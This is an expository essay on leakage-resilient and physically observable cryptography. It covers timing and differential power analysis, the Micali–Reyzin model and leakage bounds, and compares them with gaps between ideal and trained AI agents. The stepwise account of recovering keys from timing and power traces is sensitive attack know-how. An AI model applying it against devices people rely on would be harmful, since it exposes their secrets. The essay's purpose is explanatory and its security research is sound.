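# Leakage-resilient and physically observable cryptography as a model for describing how AI agents are implemented

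## Why did proven cryptography fail on real devices, and what has that to do with AI agents?

Leakage-resilient cryptography is the study of how to keep secrets safe even when the device handling them reveals some of its internal workings. It developed after researchers in the 1990s extracted secret keys from working devices without finding any flaw in their mathematics. *Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2004) gave the field an early general model that includes the information leaked by a physical computation in the definition of security.

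The theory of AI agents has a similar gap. Much of it concerns ideal agents, which are mathematically defined decision-makers that interact with the world only through specified observations and actions. Companies build implementations, which are trained programs that run on physical machines and that other people can watch, copy and modify. To judge whether the cryptographers' repair could also work for AI agents, we need to know exactly what failed in their case, and that requires some idea of what a security proof is.

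### How a security proof works

In *Challenges in Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography*, Pietrzak (2012) splits provable security into three steps: define what it means to break the system, build the system, and prove it secure. The definition is usually a security game, a formal contest between the system and an attacker. Both are randomised procedures, so the attacker has a definite probability of winning.

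For public-key encryption, the game runs as follows in the version that Shoup (2004) gives in *Sequences of Games*. A challenger, the honest party, generates a public key and a matching secret key and gives the public one to the attacker. The attacker picks two messages. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result, and the attacker has to work out which message it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of success and 1/2. The system counts as secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, explain both words informally. An upper limit on an efficient attack might be 10,000 computers running for ten years, and a negligible advantage is so small that for practical purposes it may as well be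 zero. (Formally, it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the system's security parameter grows.)

ElGamal encryption has a security proof simple enough to show in full. The scheme works in a group, here a finite set of elements that can be multiplied together. The group has a prime number q of elements, and every element is a power of a single element γ. The secret key is a random exponent x, and the public key is α = γˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a fresh random exponent y and sends β = γʸ and the product αʸ·m, where αʸ masks the message. The receiver computes βˣ, which equals αʸ because both are γˣʸ, and divides by it to recover m.

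The proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. An algorithm is given three group elements and has to tell whether they are a "real" triple (γˣ, γʸ, γˣʸ) or a triple (γˣ, γʸ, γᶻ) whose last exponent is random. In a distinguishing game like this one, an algorithm's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "real" in the two cases. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage.

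A reduction then turns any successful attacker on ElGamal into a solver of the hard problem. The solver receives a triple (α, β, δ) without knowing whether it is real or random. It gives α to the attacker as the public key, takes the attacker's two messages, picks one by a coin flip, and returns β together with δ times that message. If the attacker identifies the message, the solver answers "real"; otherwise it answers "random". When the triple is real, the attacker is playing the original game and succeeds with its usual probability. When the triple is random, δ hides the message perfectly and the attacker is right half the time. The difference between these two success rates is the attacker's advantage. An attacker with an advantage of 0.1 would therefore give a Diffie–Hellman solver with an advantage of 0.1, so no such attacker can exist if there is no such solver.

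This proof's guarantee depends on two conditions. The explicit one is that the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. The other, which is easy to miss, is that the attacker sees only the public key and one ciphertext. The receiver uses the secret exponent to decrypt, by computing βˣ, but nobody decrypts anything in this game. Stronger games let the attacker request decryptions, but the attacker gets back only a message, not how long the computation took or how much electricity it used.

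### What timing and power measurements gave away

A side channel is a way of learning about a computation other than through its specified inputs and outputs. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that running time alone could be enough to recover a whole secret exponent.

His basic target was a program that raises a known number y to a secret power x, modulo a public number n. The program starts with 1 and goes through the bits of x in turn. It multiplies the running result by y if the bit is 1, then squares the result whether the bit is 1 or 0. The attacker knows how the program works and records y and the total running time for many values of y.

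An attacker who already has the first few bits can replay the first rounds for every recorded y and predict how long the next round would take under each guess for the next bit. These predictions are informative because multiplication times vary slightly with the numbers involved. For each guess, the attacker subtracts the predicted time from each measured total. A right guess removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times bunch more closely together, while a wrong guess adds unrelated noise and spreads them out. The attacker keeps the guess that gives the smaller variance and repeats the process for the next bit with the same measurements, which reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to a couple of hundred small decisions.

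Kocher tested this timing attack on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120-MHz Pentium. One modular multiplication took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds, or about 1%. With 250 timings, the right guess for a bit produced the smaller variance in 88.5% of trials, compared with the roughly 84% his formula had predicted. An attacker who gets a bit wrong can notice and go back, because the later predictions stop matching the measurements.

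The obvious repairs do not work well. If the device performs the multiplication every time, whether or not it needs the result, the squaring steps still vary in duration. Random delays force the attacker to collect more samples, but the number needed grows only as roughly the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, adding delays with a standard deviation of one second raised the number of samples from 1,000 to ten million. He preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies its input by a secret random number before the exponentiation and corrects for it afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows what number the device is working on. Kocher conceded that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

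Three years later, in *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) did something similar with electric current. They put a small resistor in a smart card's power supply and recorded the current while the card ran DES, then a widely used cipher. The cipher's 16 rounds were visible in a single recording, and where a program branches on key bits, an attacker may be able to read those bits from it more or less directly.

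Their second method, differential power analysis, finds signals too faint to see in one recording. DES feeds its data through eight lookup tables in every round, and six key bits enter each table. The attacker guesses those six bits for one table in the last round, then uses the guess and each recording's known ciphertext to compute one bit that the chip would have handled if the guess were right. The attacker sorts the recordings by whether that bit is 1 or 0, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is right, the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip was handling that bit. Otherwise, the recordings have been sorted more or less at random, and the difference flattens towards zero. The attacker recovers 48 of the key's 56 bits by testing the 64 possible guesses for each table, and can find the other eight by trying every combination.

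In one of their measurements, the effect of a single bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary fluctuation at the same point. Averaging 10,000 recordings made the effect clear. By the time they published, they had used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 different products.

Power analysis broke DES through its implementation, and Kocher and colleagues reported that it could break implementations of almost any algorithm. DES, unlike ElGamal, has no security proof based on a hard problem, so breaking it refuted no theorem, but such a proof would not have protected it from this attack. *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Guy Rothblum, 2012) attributes the failure to the model used in security proofs. The proofs were correct, but they treated the algorithm as a black box whose keys and internal computations nobody outside can see. Pietrzak likewise attributes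 the failure to adversaries outside the anticipated model.

Other assumptions can fail besides the secrecy of the internals. Kocher's *From Proof to Practice* (2004) attributes most security failures to the false assumption that a device is reliable, closed and free of bugs. Timing and power attacks work because devices are not closed. Glitching, which means disturbing a chip until it miscalculates, makes a device unreliable. It is a form of tampering, in which an attacker changes the internal state of an implementation instead of observing it. Kocher describes a company that spent heavily to double the length of its RSA keys, an upgrade that introduced a new bug and left the company's power-analysis weaknesses in place.

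### Ideal agents, embedded agents and trained ones

The standard example of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI does not initially know its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing the percepts and drops those that contradict the history so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. For each available action, it then calculates the expected total reward up to a final step, averaging over the percepts that might follow and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

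No computer can run AIXI, because its exact actions are uncomputable. It is a standard for measuring other agents, and under some assumptions it provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. The definition puts the agent outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy, the rule that turns a history into an action, is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They mention the usual comparison with a person playing a video game.

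*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) builds its account on a comparison between two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary with fixed inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and modify herself, perhaps for the worse, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

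These differences cause problems even in simple reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent should choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Alexei would compare the two outcomes and take the ten. An embedded agent that knows its own program may work out in advance which bill it will take, in which case the probability that it takes the other is zero. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the other bill divides by this probability, which gives 0/0.

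Replacing probabilities with logical proofs creates a stranger problem. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it proves "if I take the ten, I get nothing", it takes the five. "I take the ten" is then false, and since a false statement implies anything, the sentence the agent proved is true. A proof of the sentence would therefore guarantee its truth, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that is enough to make the sentence provable. So an agent with enough time to search always takes the five.

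Embeddedness also opens up channels that the ideal definition leaves out. If the environment is large enough, Demski and Garrabrant point out, it may contain copies of the agent. Somebody who runs such a copy can see what the agent will do before it does it, much as Kocher's attacker replayed the device's computation. (The comparison with Kocher is not theirs.)

Training also makes real agents differ from ideal ones. A training artifact is a feature that a model acquires from how it was trained and that is absent from the ideal agent it is meant to realize. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality and tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.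 The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

During training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The company says this happened because some of the rewarded answers became training data, which reinforced the habit. Nobody had specified that the assistant should talk about goblins to users who never asked for a nerdy one, and no description of the intended assistant would have predicted it.

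### The abstraction gap

Theorems about ideal agents have the form "any agent that meets these conditions has this property". An implementation that violates the conditions falls outside the theorem. It may have the property anyway, or it may not, and the theorem gives no way to tell. This is the abstraction-gap argument, and AIXI itself supplies an example. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is optimal for a particular class of environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not in that class, so two AIXIs that meet have each left the territory that the optimality result covers. (Several researchers have since proposed versions of AIXI that cope better with being part of the world.)

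The argument is hard to dispute logically, but it doesn't establish much. Every physical system departs somewhere from its mathematical description, and many still work well. The important question is how much damage a given departure can do, and Kocher's results suggest that it is risky to judge this by intuition. He remarks that one might intuitively expect timing to reveal only a minor fact about a key, such as how many of its bits are 1. Yet variations of about 1% in the multiplication time were enough to attack the whole exponent.

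Cryptographers kept the theorems and changed the model, an idea Kocher and colleagues had already sketched in 1999. In the new model, a leakage function maps the internal state of an implementation to what an observer learns. The designer states which leakage functions an algorithm can remain secure under and sets an upper limit on how much they reveal. Engineers then reduce the device's leakage to meet that specification, and reviewers check whether the finished device meets it.

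For an agent, the corresponding step would be to define what information about its internal state reaches the environment, assume that at most λ bits leak, and prove how much of the ideal agent's guarantee still holds. But the environment can also alter an embedded agent, and a training artifact changes the agent's behaviour whether or not any information leaks. It is therefore far from clear that a real agent's departures from the ideal can be modelled as leakage or, if they can, that anyone can bound them.

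## How did physically observable cryptography put the device inside the model?

Physically observable cryptography involves specifying what a physical observer can and cannot learn, then checking which of cryptography's theorems still hold. Micali and Reyzin released their paper as a preprint in June 2003 and published it in 2004. They describe power and radiation attacks as a crisis for theoretical cryptography, and they chose to study the strongest observer they could, one who has access to all leaked information and can adjust the measurements while the computation runs. Others can restrict the model afterwards to study weaker attackers.

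### Five axioms about leakage

The model rests on five informal axioms:

1. Data can leak when a machine computes on it, and at no other time.
2. The same computation can leak different information on different machines.
3. What leaks depends on the measurement that the observer chooses.
4. Leakage is local. It depends on the machine's past only through the machine's present state.
5. An efficient algorithm could compute everything that leaks from the machine's internal state.

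The axiom that only computation leaks lets a device put a key into storage and treat it as safe until the next use. In exchange, the designer has to accept that anything the device touches may leak. Some version of this axiom is unavoidable. If a stored 256-bit key leaked one new bit per day, a patient attacker would have all of it in under nine months, even if the owner never used it. Micali and Reyzin need only one kind of storage that stays quiet, so if a computer's working memory leaks, the designer can keep the key on a disk. (Some recent processors do read stored data that no program has asked for, as Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SecDMP*, describe.)

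Dziembowski and Faust (2026) give another reason to limit how much of a machine an observer can measure at once. In *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing*, they still assume that only computation leaks, and they explain that if a leakage function may read the entire internal state, a single bit of leakage breaks the security of some programs, even if the leakage function is efficient. This follows from a known impossibility result about obfuscation, which says that no general method can scramble every program so thoroughly that its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. Limiting the number of leaked bits is therefore not enough to protect every program.

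The axiom does not specify how much data a machine uses at one time. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *Securing Computation Against Continuous Leakage*, divide a computation into steps and let the observer apply a new leakage function at each step, but only to the data used in that step. If a step produces a whole block of a cipher's output, the function can combine everything that went into the block. If a step is a single logic gate, the function has very little data to combine. A proof that allows larger steps is therefore stronger, because it covers observers who can combine more data at once.

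Leakage differs between machines, so whether an algorithm is secure against observation depends on the machine that runs it. For example, when two chips combine the same pair of bits, one may leak whether the bits are equal while the other leaks whether both are 1. A security proof therefore has to refer to the leakage of a particular chip or cover a class of chips.

The axiom about measurements matches what attackers do. An observer may record the current at one moment and the radiation at the next, and may choose the second measurement after seeing the first result. Some quantities cannot be measured together, and noise makes others imprecise. The formal model allows one measurement per step, but two measurements that an observer can make together count as one.

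Locality rules out a chip whose current leakage carries traces of numbers it discarded earlier. An observer who doesn't measure leakage when it occurs can't measure it later. Micali and Reyzin want this because cryptographers build large systems from small components, and they could not do that if a component leaked more when installed in a different computer. The axiom also requires a company that buys a shielded component not to damage the shielding when it assembles the machine.

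The axiom that leakage is efficiently computable prevents the device from solving hard problems for the attacker. If a chip stores the product of two large primes but has never held the primes themselves, measuring its current may reveal the product but, under this axiom, will not reveal the factors.

This axiom also makes proofs possible. In the ElGamal reduction, the solver had to imitate the challenger convincingly. If the attacker also receives leakage, the solver has to supply that too. It can compute the leakage function on any value it has, but not on a secret it doesn't have, which causes most of the difficulty in leakage proofs.

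Micali and Reyzin hope that the physical world comes close enough to the axioms for cryptography to work, but they do not claim that the axioms are exactly true.

### A machine and its leakage function

In the formal model, a physical machine is a pair (L, A). A is an abstract machine, the sort of object that cryptographers had always reasoned about. L is a leakage function with three inputs, written L(C, M, R):

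- C is the machine's current internal configuration, which includes the data it is working on and its position in the program.
- M is the measurement that the observer has chosen.
- R is a random string that represents noise, which neither side controls.

Before each step, the observer picks M, and can base the choice on everything learned so far. The machine then carries out the step, and the observer receives L(C, M, R), where R is drawn at random each time. After the machine finishes, the observer attempts the attack that the security game specifies, such as recovering the machine's input.

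Differential power analysis fits this description well. C contains the bit that the DES chip is handling, M specifies when the attacker samples the current, and R is the noise that averaging removes. Because the noise is fresh in each measurement, it only temporarily protects a device that keeps using the same key.

L can range from always returning C, which shows the observer everything, to always returning the same constant, which shows the observer nothing. Traditional cryptography is the special case in which L is constant, so nobody can see inside the device. The general model sets no numerical limit on how many bits may leak, and later work added the leakage bound λ.

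If a machine's configuration C included the whole memory, the axiom that only computation leaks would have no effect. Micali and Reyzin therefore build a computer from several smaller abstract machines that call one another as subroutines and share a memory. One machine can pass another the address of a secret without reading the secret. Each machine's C covers only its own working data, including whatever it has just read from the shared memory.

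Each of the smaller machines is paired with its own leakage function, so a complete physical computer is a collection of these pairs. In practice, this means a designer can pay for one well-protected component, let the others leak freely, and ask whether the whole computer is still secure.

### Why one-wayness became a property of a device

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Many cryptographic constructions start from one, so Micali and Reyzin needed a version that remains hard to invert when somebody watches the computation. In ordinary cryptography, a one-way function can be defined without assuming anything, although the existence of such functions is an assumption. Micali and Reyzin wanted to define their version without assumptions too.

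The obvious definition of a physically one-way function is unsatisfactory because it depends on what counts as a machine. It requires only that there be a physical machine that computes the function f and whose observers cannot invert f. If any mathematical pair (L, A) counts as a machine, we can choose a leakage function that returns nothing. Every ordinary one-way function then qualifies, and the new definition is equivalent to the old one. If only machines that somebody could actually build count, then whether f satisfies the definition depends on facts about physics and engineering.

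No theorem can rule out a world in which every device leaks its entire configuration, so it is a physical assumption that at least one device leaks less. The attempted definition mixes this assumption with a mathematical one, which Micali and Reyzin call a logical trap. They avoid it by defining one-wayness for a particular physical computer with a stated leakage function. Anybody can check on paper whether a given computer and leakage function meet the definition, but finding out whether a real chip matches them requires measurement. The equivalent for AI would be to attach a guarantee to one trained system together with what it leaks, rather than to the ideal agent it approximates.

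The weakest useful kind of one-wayness in the model is called minimal. In the game that defines it, the physical computer runs on a random k-bit input x while the observer makes measurements. The observer then receives the output y = f(x) and must find any input that produces y. The computer is a minimal one-way function if every efficient observer succeeds with only negligible probability in k. Under this definition, the computer may reveal all of y while it is still working, because the observer receives y anyway, and it may reveal part of x.

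Minimal one-way functions are enough for a signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979. For each bit of a future message, the signer picks two random numbers and publishes f of each. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the message bit is 0 or 1. To forge a signature on a different message, someone has to invert f to find at least one number that the signer kept back. The signer's device computes f on each of those numbers only once and then keeps the number in storage that does not leak, so the minimal definition covers everything the forger could have observed. The keys can sign only one message.

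A durable one-way function stays hard to invert when the observer watches the computer process the same x many times. In traditional cryptography the repetition makes no difference, because someone who has seen f(x) once learns nothing from seeing it again. With leakage, each run can reveal more of x. For example, a machine might let the observer read either the left half or the right half of a 256-bit input during each run. After one run, 128 bits are still unknown, and if f is hard to invert even with half of its input exposed, the machine is minimally one-way. After two runs, the observer can have the whole input, so it is not durable. Any device that uses a long-term key, such as a smart card, faces this risk because it processes the same secret many times.

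Leakage from a maximal one-way function does not help an observer, because a simulator that had never seen the secret could produce fake leakage that no efficient observer could distinguish from the real leakage. A computer like this is also durable, since observing it repeatedly does not help either. But this is a demanding requirement for hardware.

### Unpredictable output that does not look random

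A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is supposed to look random. The classic design, by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, uses a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges a set of values. The generator applies f repeatedly to the seed x₀, giving x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on. From each state x, it outputs one hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm given only f(x) can guess noticeably better than a coin flip.

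In one version, f raises a fixed number g to the power x modulo a prime p, and b(x) is 1 if x is at most (p − 1)/2 and 0 otherwise. With p = 19 and g = 2, the seed 4 leads to the states 16, 5, 13 and 3, whose hard-core bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Real use requires a far larger p.

Cryptographers have two definitions of quality for such a string. It is unpredictable if someone who has seen the first i bits cannot guess the next one noticeably better than by flipping a coin. It is indistinguishable from random if no efficient algorithm can tell the whole string from one made by coin flips. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that these definitions are equivalent, and cryptographers had used them interchangeably ever since, but they are not equivalent when an adversary can physically observe the computation.

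When a generator leaks, its output can be unpredictable and still be easy to distinguish from random. Suppose a generator leaks each output bit as it computes it, and leaks nothing else. The leak doesn't help an observer predict the next bit, because it contains only bits that have already been computed. But suppose the observer watches the whole run and then receives either the true output or a random string of the same length n. The observer can compare this string with the leaked bits. The true output always matches, while a random string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the observer distinguishes the two with advantage 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is almost 1.

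The following reconstruction of Yao's proof, which is not taken from Micali and Reyzin, helps show where the proof stops working. The proof turns an algorithm that distinguishes the output from random into one that predicts a bit. The predictor takes the first i true bits, adds a guess for the next bit, fills the remaining places with random bits, and gives the result to the distinguisher. If the distinguisher outputs "real", the predictor keeps its guess; otherwise it switches to the opposite bit. If the distinguisher has advantage ε on strings of length n, the predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n for at least one position. An advantage of 0.1 on a 1,000-bit string would give a predictor that is right at least 50.01% of the time at some position, and a secure generator does not allow even that when n is large enough for the asymptotic definition to apply.

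With leakage, the distinguisher's input includes measurements from the entire run, even those taken while the generator computes bit i + 1. The predictor must predict that bit before the generator computes it. It would have to simulate leakage that depends on the bit it is trying to predict, so it cannot produce the distinguisher's full input.

The application determines which definition is needed. Unpredictability is enough for a lottery that announces each number as soon as a machine draws it, because past numbers are already public. Encryption needs the stronger property when the output masks a secret message, as αʸ does in ElGamal, because an observer who has learned the output from the device can remove the mask.

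The order of the output bits also starts to matter. In the traditional theory, a string that looks random also looks random backwards, so the Blum–Micali generator can output each bit as soon as it reaches the corresponding state. But some component has to use x₂ to compute the bit b(x₂), and that component may leak x₂. In the small example, an observer who learns that x₂ is 5 can calculate the next state, 2⁵ = 32, which is 13 modulo 19, and continue from there to predict every later bit.

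The remedy is to compute all the states first and then output the bits in reverse order. The observer in the example then learns the last state, 3, when the generator outputs its first bit. To predict the next bit, the observer needs information about the previous state, which means finding the power of 2 that equals 3 modulo 19. This is easy with only 18 possible answers (it is 13), but cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can do it efficiently for a sufficiently large and suitably chosen prime. Reversing the output order can therefore make an insecure generator secure, even though the bits themselves are the same.

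### What the secure generators assume

Reversing the output does not protect the generator while it computes the chain of states. A minimal one-way permutation may leak its complete output, and here each output is the next state, which the generator must keep hidden until it is needed. An observer could learn x₁ at the start and compute everything else from it. Micali and Reyzin construct generators with a proof of security against physical observation, but any such proof requires a stronger assumption about the hardware.

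Two theorems make the trade-off clear. Their statements, numbering and proofs are reconstructed from the model and are not copied from the paper.

Theorem 1 assumes quiet storage for the states and a maximal one-way permutation with a hard-core bit, where "maximal" has the strict meaning that the leakage reveals nothing useful about the input or the output. Under these assumptions, the reversed Blum–Micali generator is unpredictable to any efficient observer, even if the component that computes the output bits leaks all the data it accesses.

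The proof is a reduction like the one for ElGamal. Suppose that some observer can predict b(xᵢ) after watching the generator output all the bits that come before it in the reversed order. A solver receives y = f(x) for an unknown random x and wants to guess b(x). It treats y as the state xᵢ₊₁ and computes the later states xᵢ₊₂, xᵢ₊₃ and so on by applying f. The observer expects two kinds of leakage:

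- For the component that computes output bits, the solver knows all the states that this component has touched so far, so it can compute the real leakage.
- For the component that computes the permutation, the solver does not know the earlier states, but it can use the simulator to produce convincing fakes.

The observer's prediction is then a guess at b(x). If the guess is correct noticeably more often than a coin flip would be, b is not a hard-core bit, contrary to assumption.

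Theorem 2 concerns indistinguishability and further assumes that the component that computes the output bits also leaks nothing useful. A simulator can then fake the leakage from the entire run without knowing the seed or the output. An observer who could distinguish the output from random with real leakage could do almost as well with fake leakage. That observer would therefore have broken the Blum–Micali generator in the traditional model, where its security proof already applies.

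Theorem 2 assumes that every component that handles a secret is safe to watch, which is uncomfortably close to its conclusion. The theorem adds that a few protected components are enough to produce a string of any polynomial length, so engineers do not have to certify each new use of the generator. Theorem 1 is more informative because it tolerates a component with no protection. But both theorems require a permutation that leaks nothing, and Kocher's measurements are a reason to doubt that ordinary chips come close to this. Later researchers looked for constructions that stay secure when every component leaks a limited amount.

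### Shielding and tampering

Shielding, internal batteries and balanced circuits all change the leakage function L, but Micali and Reyzin take L as given and do not try to explain how to build hardware that leaks less. An engineer can use the theory to work out which property a component needs, but not to build the component or show that a particular one has the property.

*Physically Observable Cryptography* also leaves out attackers who tamper with the device. The leakage function carries information from the configuration C to the observer, but nothing in the pair (L, A) lets the observer change C. Glitching is therefore outside the model, just as timing attacks were outside the older one. *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2004), which Micali co-wrote, presented a separate model at the same conference for attackers who alter a device's secret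 key.

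## How much of a secret can leak before a proof fails?

To protect devices in which every component leaks a little, cryptographers after Micali and Reyzin assumed a leakage bound λ on the number of bits that the leakage function reveals, in total or per period.

*Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* (Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, 2013) describes the simplest model of this kind, called bounded leakage. The attacker submits functions of the secret key one at a time, can base each on the previous answers, and receives results until they total λ bits. A function might return the first 20 bits of the key, the number of 1s in it, or something so complicated that no real measurement would produce it. Because the model restricts only the total length of the answers, a proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

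### Guessing the leaked bits

Small leaks do little harm to many systems. Suppose an attacker wins a security game with probability p after receiving λ leaked bits. A second attacker, who receives no leakage, can flip λ coins and give the first attacker the results in place of the leak. The coins match the real leak with probability 1/2^λ, whatever the key is, and when they match, the first attacker wins as often as before. The second attacker therefore wins with probability at least p/2^λ. If no attacker can win with probability above ε without leakage, then p is at most 2^λ·ε.

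The guesser never has to compute the leakage function, which avoids the main difficulty in leakage proofs. The argument also uses nothing specific to cryptography, so it applies to any contest with a probability of winning, including one against an AI agent.

If no attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key beats trying keys, an attacker who can test 2⁶⁰ keys finds the right one with probability 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸ when nothing leaks. Twenty leaked bits multiply this probability by at most 2²⁰, or about a million, so it becomes at most 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. This limit equals the attacker's chance against a 108-bit key with no leakage. With 68 leaked bits, the limit reaches 1 and no longer guarantees any security.

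*Overcoming Weak Expectations* (Dodis and Yu, 2012) gives a more general version in terms of min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best single guess at a secret is right. A uniformly random 128-bit key has 128 bits of min-entropy. If a key falls d bits short of its maximum min-entropy, no value of the key is more than 2ᵈ times as likely as it would be under a uniform choice, so the attacker is at most 2ᵈ times as likely to win as against a uniform key. This version also covers keys that were not uniformly random to begin with.

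Guessing works only for short leaks. A standard security proof shows only that an attacker's chance of winning is negligible, so λ can safely grow only with the logarithm of the security parameter. Alwen, Dodis and Wichs explain in *Survey: Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model* why no larger bound holds in general. For example, a one-way function could take a 10,000-bit input and ignore all but 128 bits. An observer who learns those 128 bits, 1.3% of the input, can invert the function.

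### When a single bit is too many

The guessing argument can fail completely when the attacker's task is to tell two things apart. Suppose a pseudorandom generator leaks one bit of information about its seed, the first bit of the output. The attacker then receives either the true output or a random string, and answers "real" if the first bit matches the leak. The true output always passes this test, and half of all random strings do too. The attacker's advantage is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, compared with a negligible advantage without the leak.

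The problem appears when a coin flip replaces the leaked bit. The attacker then accepts every true output if the coin is right and rejects every one if it is wrong. On average it accepts half of the true outputs and half of the random strings, so the wrong guesses cancel the right ones and its advantage is zero. This cannot happen in a game such as forging a signature, where a wrong guess at worst fails to win.

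Dodis and Yu give a similar example with the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining each of its bits with a fresh random key bit. If the first key bit is always 0, the key is only one bit short of full min-entropy, but the ciphertext reveals the first bit of every message. An attacker who submits two messages with different first bits can always tell which one the challenger encrypted.

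Some distinguishing games are sturdier because the attacker can practise. In one common game for encryption, the attacker may request encryptions of other messages under the same key. Suppose that, for a particular key, an attacker picks the right message with probability 1/2 + a, where a may be negative. Dodis and Yu use a trick that they credit to Barak and colleagues:

1. Run the attacker on a practice ciphertext whose contents are known.
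2. Run it again on the real ciphertext.
3. Keep the second answer if the practice answer was right, and reverse it otherwise.

The combined procedure is right with probability (1/2 + a)² + (1/2 − a)², which is 1/2 + 2a². Since a² is never negative, keys on which the attacker does badly no longer cancel keys on which it does well.

This argument gives a weaker bound than guessing does. If no attacker with twice the resources has an advantage above 2ε, the advantage against a key that lacks d bits of min-entropy is at most √(2ᵈε). With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and d = 20, this limit is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Hazay and colleagues note that public-key encryption also tolerates small leaks, but one-time encryption does not.

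### Why average information is the wrong measure

A leak's Shannon information, the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the key, can understate the danger. Suppose a channel reveals an entire 128-bit key one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. On average it leaks 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 bits, so by Shannon's measure 126.72 bits of uncertainty remain, even though an attacker gets the whole key one time in a hundred.

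But someone who watches the channel and then makes one guess is right at least 1% of the time. Average min-entropy measures this risk. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best guess is right, averaged over the possible leaks. Here that average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 2⁻¹²⁸, almost exactly 0.01, which gives about 6.6 bits. A channel that always reveals two bits of the key leaks more Shannon information but leaves 126 bits of min-entropy.

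The order of the calculation matters. Taking the logarithms first and then averaging them would give 126.72 bits again, because the rare worst case would have a weight of only one hundredth in the average.

Limiting the leak's length avoids this problem. Alwen and colleagues rely on a lemma that λ leaked bits reduce average min-entropy by at most λ. There are at most 2^λ possible leaks, and the observer has one best guess for each. The chance that a particular leak occurs and its guess is right is at most the chance that the best guess made without the leak is right. Adding these chances over all the leaks shows that the observer is at most 2^λ times as likely to succeed as someone guessing without the leak. The channel in the example exceeds any small λ only because it sometimes transmits all 128 bits.

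### Many secret keys for one public key

In 2008 Halderman and colleagues showed that a computer's memory chips lose their contents gradually, over seconds, after the power goes off. Their "cold boot" attacks recovered encryption keys from this memory, which contradicts the axiom that only computation leaks. *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks* (Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2009) therefore allowed any efficiently computable function of the whole secret key to leak, up to a limit on the length of the function's output.

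In Oded Regev's encryption scheme, the secret key is a list of n numbers. The public key contains many equations in those numbers, each with a small random error. Recovering the list is the "learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. After a leak, the list still has a lot of min-entropy, and multiplying it by a random matrix gives a shorter list that looks uniformly random even to someone who saw the leak. The attacker then faces the same problem with fewer unknowns. More leakage means a shorter list, so the proof has to assume that smaller problems are hard too.

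With this method, Akavia and colleagues proved that the scheme stays secure even when almost all of the key leaks, but only if the attacker chooses the leakage function before seeing the public key. Cold boot attacks meet this condition because the hardware determines which bits survive. If the attacker chooses the function after seeing the public key, the proof allows only a fraction of the key to leak, and that fraction shrinks slowly as the key grows.

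Naor and Segev (2009), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Resilient to Key Leakage*, removed most of this limitation. They showed that an efficient conversion makes any encryption scheme resistant to leakage functions fixed in advance, and suggested that this may show how weak that kind of security is. To resist stronger attackers, they let many secret keys fit the same public key, so that a short leak cannot reveal which one the owner has.

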